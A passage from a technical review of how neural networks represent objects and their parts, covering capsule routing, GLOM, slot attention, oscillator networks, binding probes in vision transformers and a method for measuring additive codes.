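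CapsNet has only two layers of capsules. The lower layer has 1,152 eight-unit capsules, arranged as 32 types at each position of a 6 × 6 grid. The upper layer has ten 16-unit capsules, one per digit. Routing therefore happens only between these two layers, and the deepest possible tree is a digit with fragments beneath it. Training pushes the length of a digit's capsule above 0.9 if the digit is present and below 0.1 if it isn't. A decoder must also rebuild the image from the correct digit's capsule, which encourages that capsule to store the pose. The training does not specify what the parts should be.

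### Clusters of votes, and wholes that predict parts

In 2018 Hinton, Sabour and Frosst proposed *EM routing*, named after expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting clusters to data. It stores an entity's pose in a matrix and its presence in a separate number. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) describes the method as treating each whole as a cluster of votes with a centre and a spread. It computes the centre and spread from the votes currently assigned to the whole, and activates wholes whose votes are close together. It then reassigns each part, favouring active wholes whose clusters make that part's vote probable.

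In the example above, the votes for A coincide and the votes for B are two units apart. If we add 0.01 to every variance, as Paik and colleagues do for stability, each part's vote is about 16 times as probable under A's cluster as under B's. A would therefore receive about 94% of each part after one round, or more once we count A's higher activation.

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the direction of prediction, so that wholes predict their parts. Each object capsule uses a matrix for the object's pose to predict the poses of its parts, as in P(mouth) = P(face) R. The model treats each part as the product of exactly one object and learns to maximize the probability of the observed parts. It needs no labels or iterative routing.

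Kosiorek and colleagues first tested the grouping stage on sets of up to 11 points. The points came from two squares and a triangle, each randomly shifted, scaled and rotated, and some points were missing. The model had to work out which points belonged to the same shape. Its best version assigned 2.8% of the points wrongly, compared with 26% for a similar model that predicted the points directly instead of through a transformation. Here we know the true tree, and the model mostly found it. But the tree has just two levels, the model is given the points instead of having to find them, and the shapes are always the same three. Without an extra penalty to keep the model's assignments sparse, the error was about 10%.

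For images, an earlier stage has to find the parts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it learned 24 small templates that look like pen strokes. Kosiorek and colleagues then grouped the images by which object capsules were active. The groups matched the digit classes for 98.7% of images, although the model had trained without labels. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 25%, not far above the 20.8% for a basic clustering method. They suggest that fixed templates are too simple for photographs and that the model can't deal with backgrounds. Each template can also appear only once per image, so a face would need two nostril capsules. All these image scores measure how well the model finds classes, which it could do while assigning some strokes to the wrong object.

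### The early results

CapsNet misclassified 0.25% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, while an ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters across the whole image, misclassified 0.39%. The difference is only about 14 images, but CapsNet had less than a quarter as many parameters. Cutting the routing from three iterations to one raised CapsNet's error to 0.29%, and without the decoder the extra iterations made no difference.

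The test on overlapping digits provides better evidence for routing. Sabour and colleagues overlaid pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average, and the network had to identify both. CapsNet's error was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. With a single routing iteration it was 7.5%, so most of the advantage came from the additional routing. This makes sense, because the task requires assigning each stroke to a digit. CapsNet could also redraw each digit separately from that digit's capsule.

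A third test measured robustness to changes in viewpoint. Sabour and colleagues trained both networks on digits in different positions and tested them on affNIST, in which the digits are also slightly rotated, stretched or slanted. They stopped CapsNet's training early so that both networks were about 99.2% accurate on digits without these distortions. On affNIST, CapsNet scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. This advantage may not come from routing. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) cites later work by Gu and Tresp, who found that removing the routing made capsule networks more robust to such transformations.

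The digit capsules do store pose. When Sabour and colleagues slightly changed one of a capsule's 16 numbers, the decoded digit became wider, thicker or more slanted, or one part of it changed, such as the loop of a 6. On CIFAR10, an ensemble of seven networks had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks on that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attribute the error partly to the varied backgrounds, because CapsNet tends to model everything in the image.

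### Does routing improve accuracy?

Paik and colleagues tested five routing methods: Sabour and colleagues' method, EM routing and three newer ones that they call OptimCaps, GroupCaps and AttnCaps. They compared each with two controls that removed routing but kept the rest of the network the same. One control gave all links equal strength, and the other drew the strengths at random from a narrow range. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10.

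| Routing method | Equal links | Random links | Three iterations | Ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by agreement | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| EM routing | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 93.1% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Only GroupCaps did better with routing, but by less than the variation between runs. Routing didn't help with new viewpoints either. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits at any angle. The same network scored 59.1% with Sabour and colleagues' routing and 61.7% with equal links.

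They also trained networks with routing and switched to equal links for the test. On photographs of toys from many angles, the switch changed the accuracy of the network with routing by agreement from 91.1% to 91.4%. In another experiment, on MNIST, they predicted the digit separately from the output capsules' activations before routing and from the final link strengths. Both predictions were right for 95.75% of the images, and exactly one was right for 1.75%. As in the example with A and B, the winner is usually clear before routing begins.

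Paik and colleagues placed a 34-layer network in front of the capsules, which may have left the capsules little to do. They say a two-layer network did no better, but give no figures. They did not test overlapping digits, the task on which routing had helped the most. More importantly, accuracy doesn't show whether a network builds trees. A network could assign every stroke to the right digit without becoming more accurate, if adding up the votes is already enough to name the digit.

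Paik and colleagues found a second problem, which they call *polarisation*. A stronger link pulls the whole's output towards the part's vote, which increases their agreement and strengthens the link further. If we continue the example, the coupling to A reaches 0.93 at the fifth iteration and exceeds 0.99 by the tenth. In the trained networks, ten iterations pushed most links to nearly 0 and a few to nearly 1. Paik and colleagues think this makes the network overconfident. But a tree requires each part to have a single parent, so polarised links would be fine if they connected parts to the right parents.

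### Looking for the tree

Mitterreiter and colleagues examined the couplings themselves. They trained 121 architectures with one to eight routing layers, 81 on MNIST digits for testing on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR10. To keep signals from fading in deep networks, they used a squashing function that shortens a capsule of length 0.1 to 0.095 instead of 0.01. They reasoned that if the couplings form a parse tree, they should change when the image contains different parts, and that if a capsule's length records whether something is present, it should not change with the viewpoint.

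They measured the first property by recording one capsule's couplings to the n capsules above it over many images and computing the standard deviation of each coupling. A capsule that always routes in the same way has a standard deviation of zero. In what they call perfect routing, a capsule sends everything to one target at a time and uses all n targets equally often, which gives a standard deviation of

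√((1/n)(1 − 1/n)),

or 0.3 for ten targets. The *routing rate* is the average standard deviation divided by this value. Multiplying it by n gives what they call the expected number of targets. A capsule is *dead* if its length stays close to zero for all images, and these figures count only living capsules as targets. The table shows averages over ten training runs of a network with 16 capsules in each layer except the last, which has ten.

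| Capsule layer | Dead capsules | Routing rate to next layer | Expected number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| 5 (output) | 0% | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing in layers 2 and 3 almost static because these layers have fewer than two expected targets. Once a capsule is active, its route is largely fixed. They attribute the greater variety in the last step to the labels, which act directly on the output capsules.

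The expected number of targets is only a rough count, since a capsule that alternated evenly between two of seven targets would score 2.9. The values for layers 2 and 3 are well below that. However, the routing rate is about the same in layer 3 as in layer 1, so the number of targets falls partly because fewer living capsules are available. A coupling that moves between 0.4 and 0.6 also adds little to the rate, although it may change which whole gets the larger share. Finally, some parts, such as nostrils, should always have the same parent, but this is a weak defence for digits, because many of them share similar strokes.

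The capsules' lengths don't indicate which parts are present either. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so they could not show which strokes a digit contained. Mitterreiter and colleagues also compared each capsule's lengths for the original images with its lengths for transformed versions. The similarity should be 1 if only the pose has changed, but in every layer before the output it fell as they rotated, slanted, scaled or shifted the images more strongly. They saw a similar drop in the original CapsNet, where it is partly intended because each lower capsule covers only one area of the image. In the networks they designed, each first-layer capsule covers the whole image, so that doesn't explain the drop.

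Dead capsules became more common in deeper networks. In a network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues use the formula for votes, Wᵢⱼuᵢ, to explain why dead capsules don't recover. During training, the change to Wᵢⱼ is proportional to uᵢ, and the learning signal that reaches uᵢ is proportional to Wᵢⱼ. If both are close to zero, neither can grow. The output capsules avoid this problem because the training objective acts on their lengths directly.

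This explains why capsules stay dead. A comparison with transformers suggests one reason they die in the first place. In a transformer, each receiving vector's attention weights over the inputs sum to one, so it always receives a full share. In routing by agreement, each part divides its output among the wholes, so a whole can receive almost nothing.

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that capsule networks do better with equal links than with routing, but their results support this only on affNIST. Their best network there scored 88% with routing and 92% with equal links. On CIFAR10, routing did at least as well as equal links in every network they list. In one with three routing layers, accuracy was 76% with routing and 20% with equal links. So routing can matter for training a deep capsule network, even if the couplings don't form a tree.

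### Fewer routing patterns

In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) tried to make the trees easier to read by rounding the couplings in a trained CapsNet to a few levels and recording, for each image, the pattern of couplings to the predicted digit. One network produced 8,147 distinct patterns for the 10,000 MNIST test images, so most images had a tree of their own. A network that had learned a small set of part-whole relations should reuse the same patterns across images.

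Their method removes weights that have little effect on the output. After they removed about 85% of the weights, the number of patterns for the digit 0 fell from 972 to 40. The average entropy of the patterns, which measures how varied they are, fell from 9.53 to 4.16 bits, and accuracy remained at 99.56%.

Fewer patterns don't necessarily mean better trees, though. With a single routing iteration, all of a network's couplings are equal, so it has zero entropy but assigns no part to any particular whole. Renzulli and colleagues also overlaid the images that shared a pattern. Some groups of 7s and 9s had a stroke in common, which is encouraging. But some groups of 0s shared a rotation or position, even though a stroke should belong to its 0 at any angle.

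The method also has practical limits. It hardly lowered the entropy when the network was trained with its decoder, as Sabour and colleagues had done. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy dropped from 58.5% to 54.0%.

Renzulli and colleagues seem to have found too much variety in the routing, and Mitterreiter and colleagues too little. Both can be right, because small fluctuations in hundreds of couplings produce thousands of different patterns without changing where any part mainly goes. Removing the fluctuations gives cleaner patterns but doesn't make the routing respond to the parts of the image.

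### What routing optimises

For several years it was unclear whether routing by agreement optimised anything. Ye, Li and Shen (2025) show in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* that it lowers the quantity

E = −Σⱼ ψ(‖sⱼ‖), where ψ(z) = z − arctan z

and sⱼ is the total input to whole j. The slope of ψ is z² / (1 + z²), the same expression that gives the length of a capsule's output. In the example with A and B, E goes from −0.21 to −0.35 to −0.52 over the three iterations and approaches −0.89 as the coupling to A approaches 1.

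Ye and colleagues prove that E decreases whenever the couplings change and that the process converges. They also show that E is concave, meaning its graph curves downwards like a dome, so its lowest point is at a corner of the allowed region. At each corner, every part gives its entire output to one whole. This explains polarisation and why routing tends towards a tree-like structure.

But E depends only on the lengths of the summed votes and does not measure whether a part belongs to a whole. Ye and colleagues tested their result on randomly generated votes, which have no correct tree. Routing still converged, and it reduced some capsules to zero.

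### Pose without a tree

*EquiCaps* (2025), by Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, makes a stronger case for capsules as a way to represent pose. The network sees two views of the same computer-drawn object and is given the rotation between them. It is trained to make the first view's pose matrices, multiplied by that rotation, match the second view's. The network has 32 output capsules and uses a simpler routing method that assigns each part to its parents based on the part's own pose, without checking for agreement.

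Konstantinou and colleagues tested the network by freezing it and training a small second network to predict the rotation between two views. The second network explained 78% of the variance when it used the output of the convolutional network that feeds the capsules, compared with 77% for a network trained directly on rotation and 75% for the best method without capsules. It explained 73% when it used the output of the capsule layers, in a version that also trained on shifted objects. Five of the six methods without capsules reached only 24% at the equivalent stage, and the sixth reached 60%.

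The capsules' poses can also be manipulated predictably. When Konstantinou and colleagues rotated an object and multiplied its pose matrices by the reverse rotation, the closest match among the stored views was within 5 degrees of the original view. Much of this must come from the training, in which the network is given the rotations and trained to behave in exactly this way. The tests also concern the pose of whole objects, and none of them checks whether the network has divided a car into wheels and doors or assigned those parts to the car.

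### Larger images and known parts

Capsule networks have also been hard to scale up. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that, as of 2023, the best capsule network had reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best transformers and convolutional networks had reached about 90%. Part of the problem is that each pair of part and whole needs its own matrix. The routing layer of the original CapsNet has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST and would need about 44 billion for full-size ImageNet pictures.

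Some of the difficulty comes from software and hardware. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) describes a capsule model that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a convolutional network and a sixteenth of the parameters, but ran much more slowly. Common software and graphics processors suit the operations of standard networks, but voting and routing use unusual ones. This may explain some of the poor results at scale, but not why part-whole trees are missing in small networks.

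Two more recent papers use capsule networks with accuracy as the goal. *MSPCaps* (2025) routes between features at several scales and reports higher accuracy than other capsule networks. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines many capsule networks into one classifier, because capsule networks work well on small datasets. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still aims to represent part-whole hierarchies, but drops capsule routing.

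A direct test needs images whose parts are known. Ordinary photographs lack that information, so *SynDaCaTE* (2025) provides artificial images that include it. In one of its experiments, a capsule model received the parts explicitly and only had to infer the wholes, but it was no more efficient at this than a convolutional network. This makes it harder to attribute capsule networks' problems to early layers finding the wrong parts, as Mitterreiter and colleagues partly do. Kosiorek and colleagues' model did have a large advantage when given the points of squares and triangles, but it predicts parts from wholes and has no routing by agreement.

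## Can groups of similar vectors stand for objects and their parts?

In 2021 Hinton, who had helped to invent capsule networks, argued that they have a more basic weakness than routing. Each capsule represents one type of part, so a car headlight and an eye must be treated as either the same type or different types. If one capsule represents both, its activity can't distinguish a car from a face. If each has its own capsule, the network can't use similarities between them, such as their positions within the whole.

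Alternatively, the same units can represent any type of part, with the type stored in their pattern of activity. A headlight and an eye can then have similar but not identical vectors. But if the groups of units are interchangeable, it is unclear which group should represent which object. Hinton's proposal avoids this choice by giving every location in the image its own units. Locations that belong to the same object settle on the same vector, and the region where the vectors match represents the object.

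### GLOM

Hinton called the proposed system GLOM, from the slang "glom together". Each location has a column of vectors, one for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. Hinton suggests about five levels, but four are enough to show how four small patches of a photograph might be represented:

| Level | Patch on left nostril | Patch on right nostril | Patch on upper lip | Patch on thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
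| 4 | person | person | person | person |
| 3 | face | face | face | hand |
| 2 | nose | nose | mouth | thumb |
| 1 | left nostril | right nostril | upper lip | thumbnail |

Each cell stands for a vector, and cells in the same row with the same word stand for nearly identical vectors. Hinton calls a region of matching vectors an *island*, and each island is one node of the parse tree. Reading up the first column gives the nostril's place in the tree: nostril, nose, face, person. Another photograph would produce different islands on the same units. Two people's faces would form separate islands, because a face vector includes the face's pose as well as its type.

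The network repeatedly updates each vector to a weighted average of four contributions:

1. a prediction from the level below in the same column, such as the face that a nose in this pose would belong to
2. a prediction from the level above, such as the part of the face that should be at this location
3. the vector's own previous value
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, which gives more weight to similar vectors.

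All the columns share the two small networks that make the predictions. The top-down network also needs the location as an input, because the same face vector has to produce a nose vector in some places and a mouth vector in others.

For the fourth contribution, the weight that location x gives to location y is

w(x, y) = exp(β Lₓ·L_y) / Σ_z exp(β Lₓ·L_z),

where Lₓ is the vector at x, the sum runs over all the locations that x attends to, and β controls how strongly the average favours similar vectors. Suppose the face-level vectors are (1, 0) on the nose, (0.8, 0.6) on the mouth and (−0.6, 0.8) on the wall behind. If β is 5 and each location also attends to itself, the nose location gives 73% of its weight to itself, 27% to the mouth and almost none to the wall. One round of averaging, without the other contributions, reduces the angle between the nose and mouth vectors from 37 to 18 degrees.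 The angle between the mouth and wall vectors grows from 90 to 99 degrees.

As in a capsule network, a nose and a mouth provide evidence for a face when they predict the same one. In GLOM, the matching predictions represent the face, so no routing is needed. A round eye has no clear orientation and could be a left or a right eye, so at first it provides little information about where the face is. EM routing keeps the eye's initial prediction fixed, whereas in GLOM the prediction improves as the eye's vector becomes more specific with information from the face level and from its neighbours.

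Hinton writes at the start of his paper that it "does not describe a working system". One problem he anticipates is *collapse*. If training rewards neighbouring vectors for being similar, the network can make all of them similar, which erases the islands. The usual remedy, *contrastive learning*, also pushes apart the vectors of things that should differ. But using it in GLOM would require knowing which locations belong to different objects, which is what GLOM is meant to determine. Hinton hoped that collapse would be less of a problem if each location could select which neighbours to resemble.

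### Slots and oscillators

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, had already tried interchangeable groups of units, which they called slots. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes the steps. The network starts with one vector per location and a small number of slots. It scores how well each slot matches each location, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. If two slots score 2 and 0 for a location, they get 88% and 12% of it, so the slots compete for locations. Each slot then averages the location vectors, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. After several rounds, each slot ideally represents one object, but no slot is nested inside another.

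Another approach groups neurons by synchronising them. According to an old idea about the brain, neurons for "blue", "square" and "toy" represent a blue square toy by being active in step. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built networks on this principle, which they call AKOrN. They started from the Kuramoto model in physics, in which oscillator i has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

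ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed of rotation and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. If two oscillators at 0 and 60 degrees don't rotate on their own and J is 1, a time step of 0.1 moves each about 5 degrees towards the other, which leaves a gap of 50 degrees. If J is −1, they move apart and the gap grows to 70 degrees. AKOrN replaces each angle with a vector of length 1, usually in more than two dimensions, learns the connections, and adds a pull from the image.

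Miyato and colleagues trained these networks without object labels, then clustered the output vectors and compared the clusters with the true objects. On CLEVRTex, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with textured objects, AKOrN scored 88.5 out of 100 for how well the clusters separated the objects. The original slot attention scored 62.4 and the best later slot model 92.9. When the objects had textures similar to the background, AKOrN scored 77.0 and the best slot model 86.2. An otherwise similar network without the oscillators did worse on every artificial dataset, so the synchronisation seems to help.

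AKOrN's clusters matched the objects in photographs better than clusters from DINO and two other standard vision models. Its average overlap with the true objects was 52.0% on the Pascal VOC dataset and 31.3% on COCO, compared with 48.3% and 35.0% for SPOT, a recent slot model. These are good results for finding objects, but AKOrN, like slot attention, produces a single grouping and not a tree. Miyato and colleagues also point out that a vector of fixed length can't show whether a feature is present or absent.

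### Attempts to build GLOM

*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) was an early experiment with a small variant of GLOM in which the parts were ellipses. In October 2026, after several years of work on the problem, Modi and Rawat still described an implementation of GLOM as elusive in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*. In 2024, they and a colleague had reported islands of similar vectors in a transformer trained only to recognise what happens in videos. That year they also presented the Asynchronous Perception Machine, which computes the vector for each location separately. It learned to copy the last layer of a large pretrained model, but its vectors collapsed when they trained it to classify images, and it could not divide images into regions. They now say they were also wrong to assume that the inner layers of a transformer naturally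 encode part-whole hierarchies.

Modi and Rawat's new version represents the relation between a part and its whole as a fixed angle between their vectors, which they call a *canonical lock*. The angle must not be zero, because a nose vector identical to the face vector would carry no information about the hierarchy. To demonstrate the system, they show a photograph of a face divided at five levels. The finest level has 11 classes, including the left eyebrow, the nose and the upper lip. They merged these by hand into seven, five, three and then two classes, so that the two eyebrows become "eyebrows", then part of "upper face", then part of "face". They trained one classifier for each level to predict its labels.

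This is weak evidence for islands. The tree comes from the labels and is the same for every face, whereas GLOM was meant to find a different tree for each image. A network that could label the 11 finest classes could also get the other four levels from a table of merges. The levels are also not fully consistent for the one face with reported accuracy. A pixel with the correct fine label should also have the correct coarse label, so accuracy should never fall as the classes merge, but it falls from 91.9% at the finest level to 90.0% at the next. If these are percentages of pixels, at least 1.9% of the face is labelled correctly as a part but assigned to the wrong whole.

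Modi and Rawat also found that their procedure for bringing parts and wholes into agreement converges even if the vectors are random, so convergence doesn't show that the islands are meaningful. Routing by agreement has the same problem. They report that the system can learn from a single training image and reach competitive accuracy on a test set, but they leave the quantitative results to a later paper.

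### Do ordinary vision transformers group patches?

A vision transformer shares some features with GLOM. It keeps one vector for each image patch, and the patches exchange information through attention, which depends on products of their vectors. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether these vectors reveal which patches belong to the same object, although nobody had designed the networks for this.

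They trained probes to take the vectors of two patches, x and y, and predict whether the patches belong to the same object. A linear probe adds a score for x to a score for y. This can't work in general, for the same reason that Lippl and Stachenfeld's additive models could not infer which items were equivalent. Multiplication solves the problem. If a unit is 1 for patches of object A and −1 for patches of object B, the product is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others. Li and colleagues' main probe therefore computes

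σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where σ turns the score into a probability. W₁ and W₂ reduce each vector to a much shorter one, and they are identical except that some rows have the opposite sign.

The test images came from ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled objects. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows each network's best layer and that layer's depth as a fraction of the network's total depth.

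| Network | What it learned to do | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match different views of an image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | Match different views of an image | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of an image | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Match different views of an image | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object | 84.2% | 0.39 |
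| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |

All of these models are transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce the signal. MAE's weak result is a bad sign for GLOM, because GLOM's main training task was also going to be filling in missing regions. However, Hinton planned to add terms that reward agreement, which MAE lacks.

In DINOv2-Large, the probe did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class, such as "car", and then compared the classes. The network must therefore encode more than the type of object. Li and colleagues then made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The network's early layers grouped similar surfaces, the middle layers increasingly separated the individual objects, and the later layers grouped all the red cars together.

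Li and colleagues also compared matching patches from four identical red cars. Subtracting one car's patch vectors from another's removes the appearance they share, and what remains should indicate which car a patch belongs to. The differences between one reference car and each of the other three formed three separate clusters when plotted in only three dimensions. The researchers conclude that the network stores the same-object signal in a small subspace. But the cars also differ in position, and the analysis counts any effect of position as part of the signal, so the clusters could partly reflect where the cars are.

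### Does the network use the signal?

Li and colleagues found that patches attend somewhat more to patches that the probe assigns to the same object, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in the middle layers they show. They then used the probe to find the part of each vector that carries the same-object signal, shuffled those parts among the patches of an image at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and retrained the small networks that divide the image into regions. Higher region scores mean more overlap with the correct regions. The training loss is DINO's own objective, and lower is better.

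| Measure | Original | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions by class | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Regions by individual object | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| Training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

In another test, they replaced each patch's signal with the average for its true object. This raised the score for individual objects from 35.1% to 37.0%. The score for classes rose to 44.9% when they moved the signal halfway to the average, but fell to 43.6% when they replaced it completely.

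This is stronger evidence that the model uses the signal than a probe alone could provide, and the training objective would plausibly favour such a signal. But shuffling also moves any other information in the subspace, such as class or position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the probe separates the signal cleanly, and that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

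### How far the signal reaches

A probe with 90.2% accuracy can still make many errors on the pairs that matter most, those from the same object. Only 27.4% of the pairs are of this kind, so if all the errors were among them, the probe would miss more than a third. Patches of the same object also tend to be close together, so a probe could do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026) therefore trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs and measured how the results depend on distance, in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*.

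The next table gives the probability that the probe, applied to an early layer of DINOv3 (DINOv2's successor), links two patches of the same object. Sizes and distances are in patches.

| Distance between patches | Objects of size 8–16 | Objects of size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.50 |

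The two columns of probabilities are similar, which suggests that distance matters more than size. Singal fitted the decline with the formula

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches for distant patches. On COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43, so distant patches of one object had less than an even chance of being linked. Two other types of probe showed the same decline, although the size of the drop varied from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3. CLIP showed it too. MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

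The probe did worst on large objects, because they contain more distant pairs of patches. It correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of 64 or more. An object that covers much of the image therefore does not form the single island that GLOM requires. Occlusion made almost no difference when Singal compared objects of the same size.

Some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches usually have similar vectors. Singal's more informative result is that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart objects of the same class than objects of different classes. With a simple measure of similarity between patch vectors, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points, so the probe picks up something beyond overall similarity. Singal suggests that the links between distant patches come mostly from their shared class. The evidence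 is thin, since Singal tested only four layers in each of two networks, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the red cars merged in later layers.

### One level or several?

Singal also paired patches on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with patches elsewhere on the whole. The probe linked these pairs as often as pairs within the whole. This fits GLOM's object level, where the nostril and lip patches share a face vector. But GLOM also needs a lower level at which the handle and the rest of the mug differ. The probe was trained on labels that treat them as one object, so its training did not teach it to detect that difference, even if the network encodes it.

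A second probe could learn whether two patches belong to the same *part*. If its groups fit inside those of the object probe, this would be evidence of two nested levels. The change from individual cars to all red cars in later layers is not such evidence, because a car is a *kind* of vehicle, not a part of the class "car".

Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, built models with separate levels for objects and parts and tested them against labelled parts. They applied slot attention twice to the patch vectors of a frozen DINOv2 network. One version found seven objects and then four parts within each, while the other found 32 parts and then grouped them into seven objects. Both learned by reconstructing the patch vectors, without labels for objects or parts.

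The top-down version found only 2.2% of the labelled parts in PACO, a dataset of photographs with marked objects and parts, and the bottom-up version found 1.7%. A part counted as found if the area shared by the predicted and true regions was at least half of their combined area. When a model found both a part and a possible parent, it assigned the part to the right object 96% to 98% of the time, but these cases covered less than 1% of the labelled parts. The top-down version also looks for parts only inside an object it has already found, which makes the correct parent much easier to identify.

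The extra level helped only slightly with other tasks. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues connected the slots to a language model and asked it questions about images. The model answered 48.6% correctly using the top-down version's part slots, 47.5% using seven ordinary slots and 48.1% using 35 ordinary slots. It answered 49.3% correctly using DINOv2's original patch vectors without slots.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues think that reconstruction gives the network too little guidance about what should count as a part. The network could represent a chair as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many smaller surfaces, and still reconstruct the image. As with the mixed factors of a VAE, something other than reconstruction has to favour one division over another. The researchers suggest video, language and interaction with objects, because things that move together or have a name are more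 likely to be the parts that people recognise.

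## How is an additive factorisation measured in a trained network?

The designers of a capsule or slot network set aside a group of units for each part, so a researcher knows where to look for it, but an ordinary network has no such group. Most single-unit scores don't help, because they give code B a zero even though it has a direction for each factor. To test for an additive code, we have to find a vector for each factor value and check how much of the representation these vectors explain.

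### Averaging over everything else

Uselis and colleagues used the following procedure to survey vision models, apart from two extra steps that come later:

1. Collect equally many images of every combination of factor values, and record the network's representation of each image.
2. Subtract the average of all the representations from each one.
3. For each value, average the centred representations that share it. The average over all red images is the vector for red.
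4. Rebuild each representation by adding the vectors for its values, such as red plus square.
5. Compare the rebuilt representations ẑ with the real ones z:

   R² = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z‖².

6. Compare the directions of the vectors, both within a factor (red and blue) and across factors (red and square).

An R² of 1 means that the code is exactly additive, and 0 means that the sums explain nothing.

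Averaging works because the red images contain every shape equally often, so the contributions of the shapes cancel. If two thirds of the red images were squares, the vector for red would include part of the vector for square. With an uneven collection, one can fit all the vectors together by least squares. Uselis and colleagues did this for ImageNet-AO, a set of images each described by an adjective and a noun. They had only 3,243 images for the 6,400 possible pairs of 80 adjectives and 80 nouns.

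A small grid inflates R². Code C, the lookup table for four pictures, scores 0.67 because its centred vectors span three dimensions and sums of two parts can account for two of them. For two factors with n values each, a lookup table scores 2/(n + 1), which is 0.18 when n is 10. The effect is negligible in the survey's version of dSprites, where 49 vectors must account for 180,000 combinations.

### Decodable but not additive

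Let x be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and y be 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Code A is then (x, y). Suppose we add a third unit equal to 3xy.

| Picture | Code (x, y, 3xy) | Rebuilt from averages |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, −1, −3) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1, −3) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 3) | (−1, −1, 0) |

The vector for red is (1, 0, 0), because the third unit's values for the red square and the red circle, 3 and −3, cancel. The same happens for every other value, so the third unit is 0 in all the rebuilt codes. Each picture therefore has a squared error of 9, for a total of 36. The squared lengths of the four codes add up to 44, so R² is 1 − 36/44, or about 0.18.

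A linear probe trained on all four pictures classifies colour perfectly, since it needs only the first unit. Suppose we instead train a maximum-margin probe for colour without the red square. The only red example is then the red circle, at (1, −1, −3). The nearest point on the line between the two blue examples is (−1, 0.8, −2.4), so the probe's weights are proportional to the difference, (2, −1.8, −0.6). If we scale the scores so that the nearest training examples get 1 and −1, the red square gets −0.89, and the probe classifies it as blue. With code A, the same procedure puts the boundary at x = 0 and classifies the red square correctly.

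The probe can succeed even when the code isn't perfectly additive. If the third unit holds a·xy, the probe classifies the missing picture correctly when a² is less than ½, or equivalently when R² is above 0.8. That threshold is specific to this family of codes and this way of training the probe.

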